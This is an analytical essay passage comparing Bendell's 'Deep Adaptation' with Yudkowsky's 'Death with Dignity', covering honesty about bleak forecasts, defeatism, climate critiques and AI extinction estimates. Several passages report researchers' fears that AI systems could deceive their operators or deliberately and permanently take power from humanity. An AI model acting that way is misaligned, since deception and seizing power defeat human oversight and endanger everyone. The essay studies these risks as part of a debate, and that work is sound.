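In the question-and-answer part of the post, Yudkowsky gives rules for behaving with dignity. He often answers a question twice, first calling something undignified and then explaining why it would make survival less likely. He thought people would reach the right answer faster by thinking about dignity than by calculating.

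Yudkowsky refuses to accept death as certain. He also writes that if he regrets his planet's death then he regrets it, and that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise. So people can stop depending emotionally on success and still want it as much as ever.

Yudkowsky spends much longer on people who assume something false because their plan needs it. He imagines a reader with a clever scheme that almost certainly won't work, who reasons that everyone will die if it fails, so he may as well act as though it will succeed. Yudkowsky's main objection is that "that's not what the surviving worlds look like". He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because people faced their situation and improved their poor chances until something turned out better than they had expected. He calls such an event a miracle, meaning that his understanding of the problem was wrong in a favourable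 way. People would be able to use a miracle because they had kept their resources and their grip on reality, whereas someone who has staked everything on one particular miracle is badly placed to use a different one.

In the 2021 question session, Yudkowsky gave an example of how to prepare. He wanted a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. He had only a few ideas for the group to try, and he called them stupid. But he thought any world that got lucky would probably need such a group, so it made sense to build one early.

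Yudkowsky had other objections to the clever scheme. People rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another fact that they think would doom them, they assume that away too. Someone who makes four independent assumptions, each with one chance in five of being right, is planning for a world with a probability of one in 625. He also thought that schemes in an untested field do much worse than they seem likely to. He would give perhaps a 50% chance to one that seemed sure to work even to him, and no chance to one that seemed 40% likely to work. The scheme also takes money and people away from more realistic work.

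Christiano agrees with this rule. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who had assumed so would probably have guessed wrong about what made it easy. He recommends maximising log odds as a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks.

Nobody can check what surviving worlds look like, so Yudkowsky's claim about them is a judgment. It is plausible, because there are many ways to be lucky and most plans that depend on one kind of luck won't benefit from the others. But researchers have to work on something specific, and a field may do better if different teams pursue different long shots than if they all prepare for anything. The rule allows this, as long as each team remembers it is pursuing a long shot and doesn't dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

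The next imagined reader asks whether to run through the streets wailing about doom. Yudkowsky recommends breaking down in private or with a trusted friend instead. He fears that public panic would lead others to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control their emotions, which would weaken the movement's position if hope appeared. He also forbids lying to keep everyone calm, partly because people who have been misled about the danger can't help when an opportunity comes.

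Yudkowsky's last rule is against abandoning ethics in desperation. He asks why anyone would break their moral rules for a scheme that will fail to save the world: "Even if you have a price, should you be that ..." He compares such schemes to robbing a bank to help the poor. Someone who pictures only the grateful poor overlooks the chance of getting caught, the harm to bank customers, and what happens to a society where people rob banks whenever they have a good cause. Somebody who expects to fail therefore has less reason to do anything terrible. Yudkowsky describes himself as a relatively safe person to be near while the world is ending. He admits that some of his self-proclaimed fans might not be, and says he failed to teach them what he knew.

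A commenter objected that people should break such rules if doing so would add even 0.00001 to the odds of survival. Another replied that most people misjudge such small gains, and that a scheme meant to raise humanity's chances slightly would often lower them. This is a good reply, because an illegal or violent act could easily discredit the people trying to prevent the disaster, and nobody can estimate a benefit of one in 100,000 well enough to weigh it against that risk.

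Yudkowsky's argument about what a ruthless plan would sacrifice is weaker on its own, because it depends on his pessimism. He allows that there might be something to debate if the world were actually going to be saved. Someone who thought a ruthless plan had an even chance of working could accept everything he says about the sacrifice and still carry out the plan. To reject the plan, they would need his other argument, that people who think they have found such a plan have almost always overlooked something, or a moral objection that doesn't depend on the odds.

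### Changing the goal or changing the measure

Yudkowsky still aims for survival, which he would consider far better than any number of dignity points earned before extinction. His colleague at MIRI described the talk of dignity as a way to restate this aim that guards against wishful thinking. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and objected only to the mindset Yudkowsky attached to that goal.

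*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by a sympathetic reader, describes the proposal as a change of goal. According to the summary, people who see no decent chance of success tend to do nothing, even when acting would give them their best chance. They could change their psychology, but this is very hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but this false belief would distort the other conclusions they draw from it. Or they could replace the goal of survival, which is all or nothing, with raising the log odds of survival, where any progress counts. The new goal might also lead to bad decisions, but the summary presents this as the smaller risk.

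The summary explains well why the idea might help, but "measure" is the better word, because Yudkowsky wants people to go back to the probability of survival when it conflicts with the log odds. Someone who instead chose the project with better average log odds but a worse chance of survival really would have changed the goal.

Bendell does change the goal, from saving the old way of life to reducing harm. He can do so because people can still reduce harm, to varying degrees, after that way of life is lost. The coastal town's residents, for example, may lose their main employer but keep their clinic and clean water.

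No one can work towards a better aftermath of extinction, so the only partial progress Yudkowsky's colleagues can make is to raise the chance that humanity survives. Residents of the town can check whether the clinic is still open, but Yudkowsky's colleagues can never observe a dignity point. Whether or not humanity survives advanced AI, the outcome won't show whether a particular project doubled the odds of survival.

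## The case for saying openly that failure is likely

Campaigners often worry that people will stop working for a cause if they hear it is lost. Bendell and Yudkowsky both thought this worry was no excuse for hiding a bleak forecast, but they gave different reasons.

### Bendell's reply to Michael Mann and Alex Steffen

In 2017 *New York* magazine published an article by David Wallace-Wells that vividly described what rapid warming could do to people. The climate scientist Michael Mann warned against presenting the problem "as unsolvable" and feeding a sense of doom. Alex Steffen wrote that dropping the dire truth on "unsupported readers" produces fear rather than action. Bendell complained that such critics were discussing what the public should hear instead of whether the article was accurate. He found it odd that people would limit their own inquiry because of how the results might sound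 to others.

He also thought they were paternalistic to assume that experts could cope with the facts but the public could not. He cited a 2017 survey of more than 8,000 people in eight countries, in which 84% agreed at least somewhat that climate change was a global catastrophic risk. If the public was already this worried, he argued, experts who thought they had to protect it might be deluding themselves.

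The critics also had not shown that dire news makes people hopeless. Psychologists study this question, and Bendell cited some evidence, which he called inconclusive, that people support emissions cuts more when they hear about damage happening now. He suspected that people who made the claim about hopelessness without evidence did not really want to know whether it was true.

Bendell is right that this is a question for research, but he overlooked part of what Mann and Steffen said. Mann objected to calling the problem unsolvable, which is a complaint about accuracy if people can still solve it. Most people surveyed feared a catastrophe, but they may also have believed that governments could prevent it. News of present damage also differs from news that it is too late. Steffen warned about "unsupported" readers. Bendell agrees that people need support, and his revised edition directs readers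 to support networks before the argument begins.

### Two kinds of denial

Bendell thought many environmentalists were avoiding the subject for their own sake as well as the public's. He borrowed the idea of "interpretative denial" from the philosopher John Foster, who had drawn on the sociologist Stanley Cohen. People in this kind of denial accept the facts but interpret them in a way that feels safer. For example, somebody might accept that the climate is in crisis but expect a spiritual reconnection with nature to produce solutions that nobody can yet imagine.

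People in implicative denial recognise that the facts have troubling implications, but busy themselves with activities that don't follow from a full assessment of the situation. They can do these things sincerely without asking whether they could be enough. Foster's examples include signing online petitions, giving up flying, and taking some part in a local Transition Towns group, which tries to make a community less dependent on fossil fuels.

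Some of the motives Bendell named are personal. People avoid saying things that their social group does not want to hear. They also fear death, and the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that they cope by investing in a culture that will outlast them. Bendell thought news of collapse was especially hard to accept because collapse threatens that culture too. Environmental professionals may also resist the news because their income and self-respect may depend on believing that sustainability work is succeeding.

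Other motives are institutional. Charities, companies and political parties have no obvious interest in telling their members, customers and voters that collapse is likely. Bendell recalled WWF's forgotten timber targets, and remarked that if the staff of leading environmental groups were on performance-related pay, they would probably owe their donors money. He also thought scientists were too cautious, and cited a 2013 study which found that they tend to err "on the side of least drama".

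These incentives are real, but they have not kept everyone quiet. Scientists' Warning pointed out that WWF has issued dire warnings about wildlife and that many climate scientists joined Extinction Rebellion's protests. Academics can also become well known by making frightening predictions. In 2019, more than 3,000 experts signed a letter to *Science* that called young climate protesters' concerns justified (McIntosh (2020), in *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate*). The letter did not call collapse inevitable. Bendell could attribute that to denial, and his critics to a lack of evidence.

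### Yudkowsky's case against reassuring lies

In Yudkowsky's April 2022 post, an imagined reader proposes telling everyone that things are fine. The reader argues that calm people would not interfere and hopeful supporters would provide more resources. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lied, their words would no longer carry any information. Listeners learn something from a statement only if the speaker would have said something different had the facts been different. If safety researchers say they have a system under control whether or not they do, an official learns nothing from the claim.

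False reassurance would do the most harm if a real chance of survival appeared. Suppose researchers found a reliable way to detect when an AI system was deceiving its operators, but needed every major company to stop training new systems while they applied it. They would need executives and governments to believe them quickly. If they had spent years reassuring everyone, they would have to admit that the danger was real and that they had lied about it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could undo such a deception in time.

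He also considered the risk that frank talk would drive some people to desperation. He wrote that he had tried for a while not to panic people, and it had not worked. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked about the danger, even if others panicked.

Still, Yudkowsky let reluctant readers dismiss his message. He expected people who believed advanced AI was thirty years away to be happier and more productive if they kept believing it, and he half-pretended that the whole post was an April Fools' joke. This fits badly with his rule against deceiving people to keep them calm, and Bendell might well have called it paternalistic.

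Both men refuse to adjust what they say to how their audience is likely to feel. But Bendell wants people to hear the forecast so that they can reconsider their lives, while Yudkowsky wants to protect trust among people who may have to act together. Bendell is arguing mainly against silence and Yudkowsky against lying. Lying is easier to condemn, since a researcher who keeps her estimate of the risk to herself has not made her other statements worthless. Yudkowsky's argument also applies to optimists, because they too need people to believe them.

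At most, the two arguments show that people who expect failure should say so, with only as much confidence as their evidence supports. They don't show that failure is likely. People who honestly report a wrong forecast still spread an error, and Scientists' Warning noted that people had changed their life plans largely because of Bendell's paper.

### Arctic ice, methane and non-linear change

Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, who wrote the Scientists' Warning critique of July 2020, were members of Extinction Rebellion and other climate movements. They agreed with Bendell that there was a climate emergency and that some form of collapse was plausible, but denied that climate science showed it was inevitable.

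They first criticized his claim about Arctic sea ice. White ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so melting ice causes more warming. The 2018 paper relied on Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, who expected an ice-free summer within a few years. Bendell wrote that this would add 50% to the warming caused by humanity's carbon dioxide. Scientists' Warning calculated this as about 0.4°C and replied that ice-free summers would add only 0.15 to 0.2°C, about half of which had already happened. An extra 0.4°C would require the Arctic to be free of ice all year. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, which did not happen.

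Bendell published a long set of annotations on the critique. He conceded that he had confused an ice-free summer with an ice-free year, and corrected the paper. He denied giving a date himself, since he had only reported Wadhams's. He also objected that his critics relied on a blog by one researcher, David Armstrong McKay, who had far less experience than Wadhams. But McKay was summarising several studies, and Wadhams's prediction had already failed despite his experience.

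The argument about methane concerns a much larger danger, the release of gas frozen in the Arctic seabed. Over twenty years, a ton of methane traps about 84 times as much heat as a ton of carbon dioxide. Under one hypothesis, warming could release up to 50 billion tons within a few years, which would multiply the amount in the atmosphere by twelve. Scientists' Warning cited reviews that found such a release unlikely this century, partly because microbes consume much of the gas before it leaves the water. The critique put Arctic emissions from permafrost and frozen seabed deposits at 2 to 10 million tons a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuels.

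Bendell replied that he had never said methane was being released from the seabed. He had discussed studies on both sides and concluded that the scientists' reassurances were inconclusive. He also argued that finding other sources of methane does not rule out the seabed. He has a point, because instruments over the Arctic Ocean are scarce and the possible harm is enormous. But his paper called collapse inevitable, and uncertain measurements only justify calling it a risk.

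They also disagreed about the word "non-linear", which describes change that is not proportional to its cause. The 2018 paper treated such change in the climate as a sign that warming had become unstoppable. Scientists' Warning compared this to watching a baby grow and concluding that an 80-year-old must be 100 feet tall. Bendell called the criticism reasonable but irrelevant. In the new edition he admitted that non-linear change need not be exponential, but he still thought it reasonable to consider processes as massive as rising seas unstoppable. According to a 2019 *Nature* article he cited, nine parts of the climate system showed signs of tipping into self-reinforcing change, and the world "might" have crossed the threshold for a chain of such changes.

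The critics also made mistakes. They attacked a scenario in which collapse causes nuclear power stations to melt down and kills everyone, and said Bendell seemed to take it seriously, but he had included it in a survey of other people's beliefs. In the revised edition, published after the critique, he added that he could find no evidence for or against it.

The most serious criticism of Bendell was that he had not explained how climate change would cause a collapse. He accepted this and recommended a book by other writers on the subject. Even if his claims about the ice and the methane had been right, they would not have explained how a collapse would follow.

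### Gavin Schmidt's comments

Gavin Schmidt directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, one of the main centres of climate modelling. According to McIntosh, Schmidt had said publicly that the paper mixed valid points with unjustified statements and was "not based on anything real". Bendell asked him for specific comments and replied to them in a blog post in February 2020. Several of the comments concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

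| Claim in the 2018 paper | Schmidt's comment | Bendell's response |
|---|---|---|
| The IPCC assumes that sea level rises at a constant rate | Untrue; that would mean only about 10 more inches by 2100, and all predictions are higher | Withdrew the claim, but said the IPCC still underestimates the rise |
| Temperatures are higher than models predicted | Untrue | Agreed the models were "fairly accurate", but put them about 0.16°C too low |
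| Rising seas will cause serious problems for billions | Ten times too high; about 100 million people live within a metre of high tide | Said no correction was needed, then changed "billions" to "hundreds of millions" in the 2020 edition |
| Most climate models ignored methane | Untrue; it has long been a standard part of them | Admitted a mistake, but said models since 2005 include too little |
| Wadhams's forecast for Arctic ice | "Not credible", because he had only extended a curve | Defended the method because it uses observations |

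Bendell counted two minor corrections and two clarifications, and said none of the paper's main points had changed. He was right that no single correction was decisive. But the corrected errors in the table had all exaggerated either the danger or the failings of mainstream science. This suggests he chose his evidence selectively, which matters more than the size of any one mistake.

Other scientists disagreed about how useful the paper was. McIntosh quotes Myles Allen of Oxford, who compared its science to that of the anti-vaccine campaign, and the retired climate scientist Will Steffen, who thought Bendell might be "ahead of the game" in warning people what to prepare for.

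More recent assessments support Bendell's alarm more than his certainty. The World Meteorological Organization reported in 2025 that 2024 was probably the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point. Losing the reefs is a disaster for the people who depend on them, but it does not drive global warming the way melting ice does.

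The 2020 edition of Bendell's "Deep Adaptation" cited models that projected more than 6°C of warming by the end of the century on current emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8°C under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their pledges. Both outcomes would be dangerous, but the difference between them depends on what governments do. Even if the dozen climate claims that Bendell defended in September 2026 are all now close to consensus, they don't establish what governments will do.

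### Other AI researchers' estimates

Yudkowsky's forecast depended more on arguments about machines that did not yet exist than on measurements. Paul Christiano shared many of his fears in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published in June 2022. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, and he thought no existing plan for aligning them was very likely to work without much more development.

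Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much researchers could learn before making a fatal mistake. Both thought that people would have to get alignment right the first time failure could be catastrophic. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often inferred from this that earlier experiments could teach researchers nothing. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal by studying smaller failures in weaker systems. He worried instead that companies could build profitable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to finish this research before they pushed ahead.

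Christiano also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research before any became catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky expected AI abilities to jump more sharply, leaving little time to use that help. If Christiano is right, researchers will have far more help with the hardest problems than they have had so far.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also drew different lessons from MIRI's failure to solve alignment. Christiano thought the failure was weak evidence that the problem was nearly impossible, because society had put very little effort into solving it. He added that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was, and that Yudkowsky's assertions were "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

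In the discussion of the April post, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI said that most people working full-time on alignment thought doom was far less likely than Yudkowsky did. He thought very highly of Yudkowsky's reasoning, but noted that the founders of a young, messy field can go wrong more easily than authorities in an established science.

Christiano's estimate was far below Yudkowsky's. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at roughly 10%, and said many people who cared about AI risk would put it higher. He guessed that good work might cut it to 5%, and that one additional person might contribute a thousandth of that improvement. This would reduce the risk by one in 20,000, which he called a good deal. On these numbers, people have a strong reason to work on the problem even if they don't expect to fail.

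By September 2026, researchers were discussing such estimates in front of a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies, in a post, of gambling with people's lives. The post received more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) said his resignation had brought AI risk to public attention.

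Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. Axios reported that some other researchers put it at 20% and some far higher.

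Christiano had also become more worried. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would permanently lose control of AI in the very near term. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, and its Safety and Security Committee, and said alignment was still a difficult technical problem.

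These statements justify talking openly about extinction, but they don't support Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that survival was unattainable. If the risk is 10%, humanity is nine times as likely to survive as to die out. Hubinger gave a minimum for a single decade, so he may think the total risk is much higher. But to conclude that extinction is nearly certain, a reader has to accept the arguments about experiments and sudden jumps that Christiano rejects.

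### Explaining disagreement as denial

When the 2020 critics urged climate groups to disavow the claim that collapse was inevitable, Bendell recommended that they look into the psychological idea of disavowal, the denial of upsetting truths. He wrote that the scientists who had helped the critics illustrated a wider problem of denial, and that if those scientists felt insulted by this, their reaction showed how denial sustains itself. In his reply to Schmidt, he suggested that debating measurements and models can be a distraction that gives people a feeling of control.

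Bendell can count scientists' agreement as support for his forecast, and their disagreement or offence as support for his theory of denial. Anyone who reasons this way will find it hard to discover that he is wrong. The theory may well describe many people, but it cannot show whether they are mistaken, because a scientist who is terrified of death may still be right about how much warming an ice-free summer would cause.

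Bendell corrected particular sentences when critics showed him errors, so he still responded to evidence. But the theory made it easier for him to keep his conclusion as the evidence he had given for it weakened.

His critics sometimes reasoned in the same way. Scientists' Warning said that Deep Adaptation feels right to its believers much as a cult does to its members. McIntosh called alarmism another form of denial, and suggested that people who have staked a lot on a prophecy may start to look for signs that it is coming true, and perhaps even hope for them. This may be a fair description of some of Bendell's readers, but it is no better an argument against his forecast than accusing skeptics of denial is an argument for it.

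People in the AI debate also question each other's motives. Yudkowsky described some hopeful schemes as escape routes from unpleasant thoughts. After Christiano published his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one reader replied that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers to behave with low integrity, and took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies. This worry is reasonable and resembles Bendell's point about charities, but it does not rebut the arguments Christiano had published in 2022. Hubinger also gave his alarming estimate while working for an AI company.

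Yudkowsky has at least invited open disagreement. When a commenter on Christiano's list said they had privately written a similar one, someone who was evidently Yudkowsky replied "Why privately?!" and urged people to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. But Christiano complained that people with Yudkowsky's views had often made it hard to engage with them.

Christiano suggested a better test than examining anyone's motives. He argued that if the past twenty years had supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, Yudkowsky should be able to predict the next few years better than people who did not share it. Christiano offered to make competing predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thought would test this. People who forecast extinction especially need smaller tests like these, because no one would survive to confirm that they were right.

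## The charge of defeatism and the replies

People who accept a bleak forecast may still object to its effect on those who hear it. Critics of Bendell and Yudkowsky call their stance defeatist, which can mean that it leads people to quit, to carry on with less effort, or to work as hard as before on something that does less good.

Neither "Deep Adaptation" nor "Death with Dignity" calls for quitting. Bendell wanted more work on emissions, and Yudkowsky called the idea of giving up ridiculous. Readers may have quit anyway, but showing that would require evidence about those readers.

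The complaint about trying less fits Yudkowsky better. He wrote that he had slowed down and could be kind to himself, but also that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. Researchers can read the post as permission to rest or as a reason to continue, depending on how tired they are. Bendell made a similar admission in his 2018 paper, writing that thinking about near-term human extinction could lead him to focus on "truth, love and joy in the now" but could also make him lose interest in planning. He always came back to the view that nobody knows the future and that ignoring it might backfire.

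The complaint about less useful work applies most to Bendell, because he openly wants readers to consider changing what they do. A sustainability manager who leaves her job to organise a local currency stops cutting her company's emissions. Whether that is a loss depends on how much she was cutting and how soon her town will need its own currency.

### Rebelling against a government that will soon fall

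Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt were writing to fellow members of Extinction Rebellion (XR), whose protesters break the law to make governments cut emissions. They argued in the Scientists' Warning critique that mass civil disobedience would make no sense if collapse were certain, because the governments it targets would soon fall apart. They thought rebellion was justified because governments could protect people but were failing to, and that it would be "both pointless and unjustified" if governments couldn't.

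In his annotations on the critique, Bendell asked why so many people who expect collapse take part in civil disobedience. He credited the power of having nothing to lose. Someone who no longer expects a career or a pension, for instance, risks less by getting a criminal record. He also pointed out that Karl Marx predicted the collapse of capitalism and that this did not make Marx's followers apathetic.

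These examples show that people who expect collapse sometimes rebel, but not that they have a good reason to. The comparison with Marx is particularly weak, because Marxists expected something better to follow capitalism, and people who expect hunger and war have much less to look forward to.

Bendell's better answer was that XR, if it took collapse seriously, could demand policies to secure food supplies, payment systems that would survive a financial crash, and urgent checks on whether nuclear power stations and other industrial sites could withstand a collapse. A government can make a nuclear power station safer next year even if it will fall in fifteen years. So the critics' argument works only if governments are about to fall, or if preventing collapse is the only aim that justifies breaking the law.

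These demands would still compete with the one XR already makes. A protest movement can usually win only a few concessions from a government, and campaigning for emergency food stores would leave XR less time to campaign against new oil fields. Bendell's answer refutes the claim that rebellion would be pointless, but not the complaint about less useful work.

The critics also worried that people who assume the Amazon rainforest is doomed may overlook those who are destroying it, and may be less inclined to support the Indigenous communities defending their land. If natural forces really had doomed those communities' way of life, helping them move would make more sense. Bendell misread this as a claim that people should care about justice only when it helps to manage the climate, and called the idea "revolting". The critics were warning that a loss people are choosing to cause can start to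 look like a natural disaster. Bendell's readers can avoid this mistake by remembering who is responsible, although the word "inevitable" makes that harder.

### Demotivation and a disputed quotation

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt also argued that belief in inevitable collapse harms people's mental health and discourages them from acting. They cited a survey of 50,000 people, but Bendell disputed what it showed. They conceded that Deep Adaptation has the opposite effect on some readers, who have been distressed by the gap between what the crisis demands and what society is doing about it, and who feel relieved when somebody tells them that they are right and everyone else is wrong.

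*Is Deep Adaptation flawed science?*, a shorter version of the critique published in The Ecologist, says that paralysis is counterproductive "because we know that action still works". Bendell would agree that some action works, but not that it can still prevent collapse. This part of the critique therefore depends on his forecast being wrong.

The longer critique argued that the paper encourages paralysis and, as evidence, quoted it as claiming that "there is no 'effective' response" to the crisis. Bendell called this "a fake quote, as it is not in the DA paper".

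Bendell did write these words, in a letter to the journal's editor that he appended to the 2018 paper and also published on his blog (Bendell 2018, *The study on collapse they thought you should not*). A reviewer had summarised the paper as introducing deep adaptation "as an effective response to climate change". Bendell thought this was a fundamental misunderstanding and replied, "There is no 'effective' response." The critics should have said that they were quoting the letter, as they did when they quoted it elsewhere in the critique, but Bendell was wrong to call the quotation fake.

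The sentence is less damning in context. He was telling the reviewer that deep adaptation would not solve climate change, and the quotation marks suggest that he was rejecting the reviewer's idea of effectiveness. A response can be worthwhile without solving the problem, and in the same document he called for ambitious work on emissions. Still, "there is no effective response" is discouraging to people who are deciding whether to respond, and he could have made his meaning clear in a few more words.

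Bendell's most important reply was that his critics had mistaken his personal view for a requirement of Deep Adaptation. He wrote that he believed collapse was inevitable, but that the framework "has never required a belief in inevitable societal collapse". This was true by 2020. He had been describing the framework more broadly since 2019, and people who thought collapse was merely likely could join its groups.

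It was not true in 2018, when the paper's abstract made inevitable collapse the premise of the agenda. The University of Cumbria's record still carries that abstract. In his annotations, Bendell accepted that the original stated a premise, but he quoted it in the second edition's broader wording. The critics described the paper correctly, although they should have looked at how the community had changed since 2018.

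The broader premise greatly weakens the charge of defeatism, because people who are unsure about collapse can try to prevent it while preparing for it, just as they fit smoke alarms and buy fire insurance. Bendell noted that his critics themselves recommended treating collapse as a distinct possibility, and replied that the community already held this view. But one of the community's Facebook groups discouraged posts about cutting emissions. Bendell explained that many groups working on emissions don't want posts about adaptation either. This is a fair way to run a discussion group, as long as its members discuss emissions elsewhere.

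### Legitimacy, planning and justice

XR's first demand was that governments "Tell the Truth", so the critics thought the movement would look especially bad if it spread errors. Opponents could dismiss all its claims as alarmist, and scientists might withdraw their support. More than a thousand scientists had publicly backed peaceful civil disobedience, and some had appeared as expert witnesses at protesters' trials.

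Bendell replied that he could find no case of a reporter challenging XR about his paper, and that XR had never predicted inevitable collapse. The first point is some evidence that the paper had not yet caused public embarrassment. But his search could have missed the harm the critics feared most, because a scientist's decision not to testify for a protester wouldn't make the news.

He also thought that scientists had damaged XR by being too cautious. Before its protests in October 2019, scientists in the movement told its spokespeople that there was no scientific consensus on whether humanity risked extinction. According to Bendell, the spokespeople could then only say on television that it was complicated. He wanted them to cite two climate scientists who, as he read them, had put the chance of human extinction this century at one in twenty. A spokesperson could honestly report such an estimate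 and say whose it was. But this argument for talking about a risk doesn't answer the critics, who were objecting to claims of certainty.

The critics also feared that people who expected the end soon would stop planning for the long term. A small group of protesters had disrupted the London Underground at Canning Town, against the wishes of the wider movement. One of them reportedly justified the action with the predictions of Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist who expects near-term human extinction. The critics thought a fair transition away from fossil fuels would take decades of work with governments, banks and universities, even if XR won.

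Bendell answered that his paper predicted the end of industrial consumer societies, not of humanity, and that the Deep Adaptation Facebook group forbade members to cite extinction as a reason not to engage positively with their situation. The Canning Town protester was citing McPherson, so the incident is little evidence of Bendell's influence. Bendell also pointed out that ordinary adaptation planners need to know how fast conditions will change, or they will invest in the wrong things. A council that expects the sea to reach a road in twenty years shouldn't pay for roadworks meant to last eighty. People who expect collapse may have good reasons to plan for shorter periods, but if they are wrong, they will have neglected work that takes decades.

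The complaint about justice has the most support in the paper's text. The critics searched its 13,181 words and found no use of "justice", "equality", "racial" or "colonial". They saw two ways to read Bendell and objected to both. If rich countries will collapse only after poor ones have suffered far more, telling Western readers to look after their own communities resembles saving the people already in the lifeboat. If everyone is equally doomed, he ignores that poorer people face the worst effects and did the least to cause them. The critics noted that India emits at most a seventh as much carbon dioxide per person as the United States.

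Bendell replied that he had written for Western professionals in corporate sustainability and could not cover everything. He had previously worked on equality and development at a United Nations research institute, and by 2020 the Deep Adaptation Forum had a discussion group on diversity and decolonisation. The paper is also a little broader than the word search suggests. It calls for support for refugees from collapsing societies, and for people to come together "in solidarity" against a system that makes them damage the environment. But it doesn't discuss what rich countries owe to poor ones, which it could have covered in a paragraph.

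Bendell also replied that a collapse of consumer societies would not mean doom for the hundreds of millions of people who suffer under the present global system. Some of them might be better off without mines and plantations that serve distant customers. But many also depend on imported grain, medicines and fertiliser, and Bendell himself predicted starvation and war in his paper. He would need to explain why these would not harm the poorest people.

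The critics also accused Bendell of softening the history of Native Americans by writing about "their new lifestyle". He called this a misquotation, but the 2018 paper does refer to the values people would need "in their new lifestyle on the reservation". He had meant to express respect for how the chiefs coped. The critics thought climate campaigners had more to learn from Indigenous peoples' long resistance to colonial rule, and Bendell's second edition moved towards that view.

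### Mann's charge of doomism

In 2017, Michael Mann criticised a magazine article, warning against feeding a sense of inevitability. In his 2021 book *The New Climate War*, he made doomism part of a larger argument about how the fossil fuel industry and its allies delay action. He argued that people who think it is too late may do as little as people who deny the problem, which suits anyone who profits from delay.

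Mann's comparison works for readers who give up, but not for Bendell, who supports large emissions cuts, because fossil fuel companies gain nothing from a pessimist who votes and protests against them. Mann's argument is strongest against people who repeat the forecast without the rest of the paper. "It's too late" is easy to repeat, and few people who hear it will read what Bendell thinks they should do.

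Bendell called "doomism" an undefined pejorative that lets people dismiss an idea without examining it. He said his critics were the real defeatists because they give up "intellectually and emotionally" as soon as they consider that consumer society might end. The critics accuse Bendell of giving up on preventing collapse, while he accuses them of giving up on living well after it.

Some readers accept Bendell's forecast and still take the charge seriously. In an article for the Post Carbon Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the end of the fossil fuel era, a sympathetic writer judged that the evidence favoured Bendell's conclusion, with a few caveats. The writer argued that societies have learned to solve their problems with economic growth powered by fossil fuels, but that growth is now making the problems worse and nobody has another plan. The writer also described activists'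 worry that the people who know most about the climate crisis are the most likely to drive change, so the movement would suffer far out of proportion to their number if they became resigned.

### "Tantamount to giving up"

The best-known protest against Yudkowsky's post came from a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who opened with a profanity. Whatever the chance of success and whatever the best strategy, AI_WAIFU did not want to describe their goal as helping humanity die with dignity, because that felt like giving up.

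AI_WAIFU's first reason was that, if humanity survived, they did not want to look back on having adopted that goal. The second was that they doubted they would fight nearly as hard for it. They needed a future exciting enough to work for, and joked, "I want a catgirl volcano lair not 'dignity'." People working for something they would love to have may put up with more than people trying to fail with dignity.

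Yudkowsky could reply that he had defined dignity as a better chance of survival, so anyone pursuing it is fighting for the same future. But AI_WAIFU was talking about how the phrase feels, and a definition may not change that. Someone who knows that a surgeon's "minor procedure" involves a general anaesthetic can still find the name reassuring. Similarly, the word "die" can discourage someone who knows how Yudkowsky defined dignity.

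AI_WAIFU also complained that the post clashed with the heroes of the community's own fiction, including Harry Potter in a novel by Yudkowsky. Another commenter replied that Harry has magic, but said the correct answer was that Harry doesn't exist. A third thought that replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout would have kept the post just as accurate and had a better effect on readers.

Other commenters saw a danger in refusing to feel pessimistic. One imagined a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be so valuable. The evidence against the project mounts, but he thinks the stakes are too high to give up. His determination keeps him working and also prevents him from noticing that he should be doing something else. The MIRI colleague who had corrected rumours about the post liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's comment. He thought AI_WAIFU was guarding against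 losing motivation and Yudkowsky against losing sight of reality.

### "Playing to your outs"

Jeffrey Ladish tried to guard against both. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he proposed the phrase "play to your outs", which comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Eli Rose had brought it up when they discussed Yudkowsky's post. An "out" is an unlikely event that would let a losing player win, such as drawing the right card.

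Suppose a player will lose on her opponent's next turn unless she draws one particular card from the thirty left in her deck. She could use her remaining resources on an attack that makes the defeat less lopsided, but then she couldn't play the winning card if she drew it. She should save them and play as though the card is coming, because her choice matters only if it does. She can do this while knowing that she will lose 29 times out of 30.

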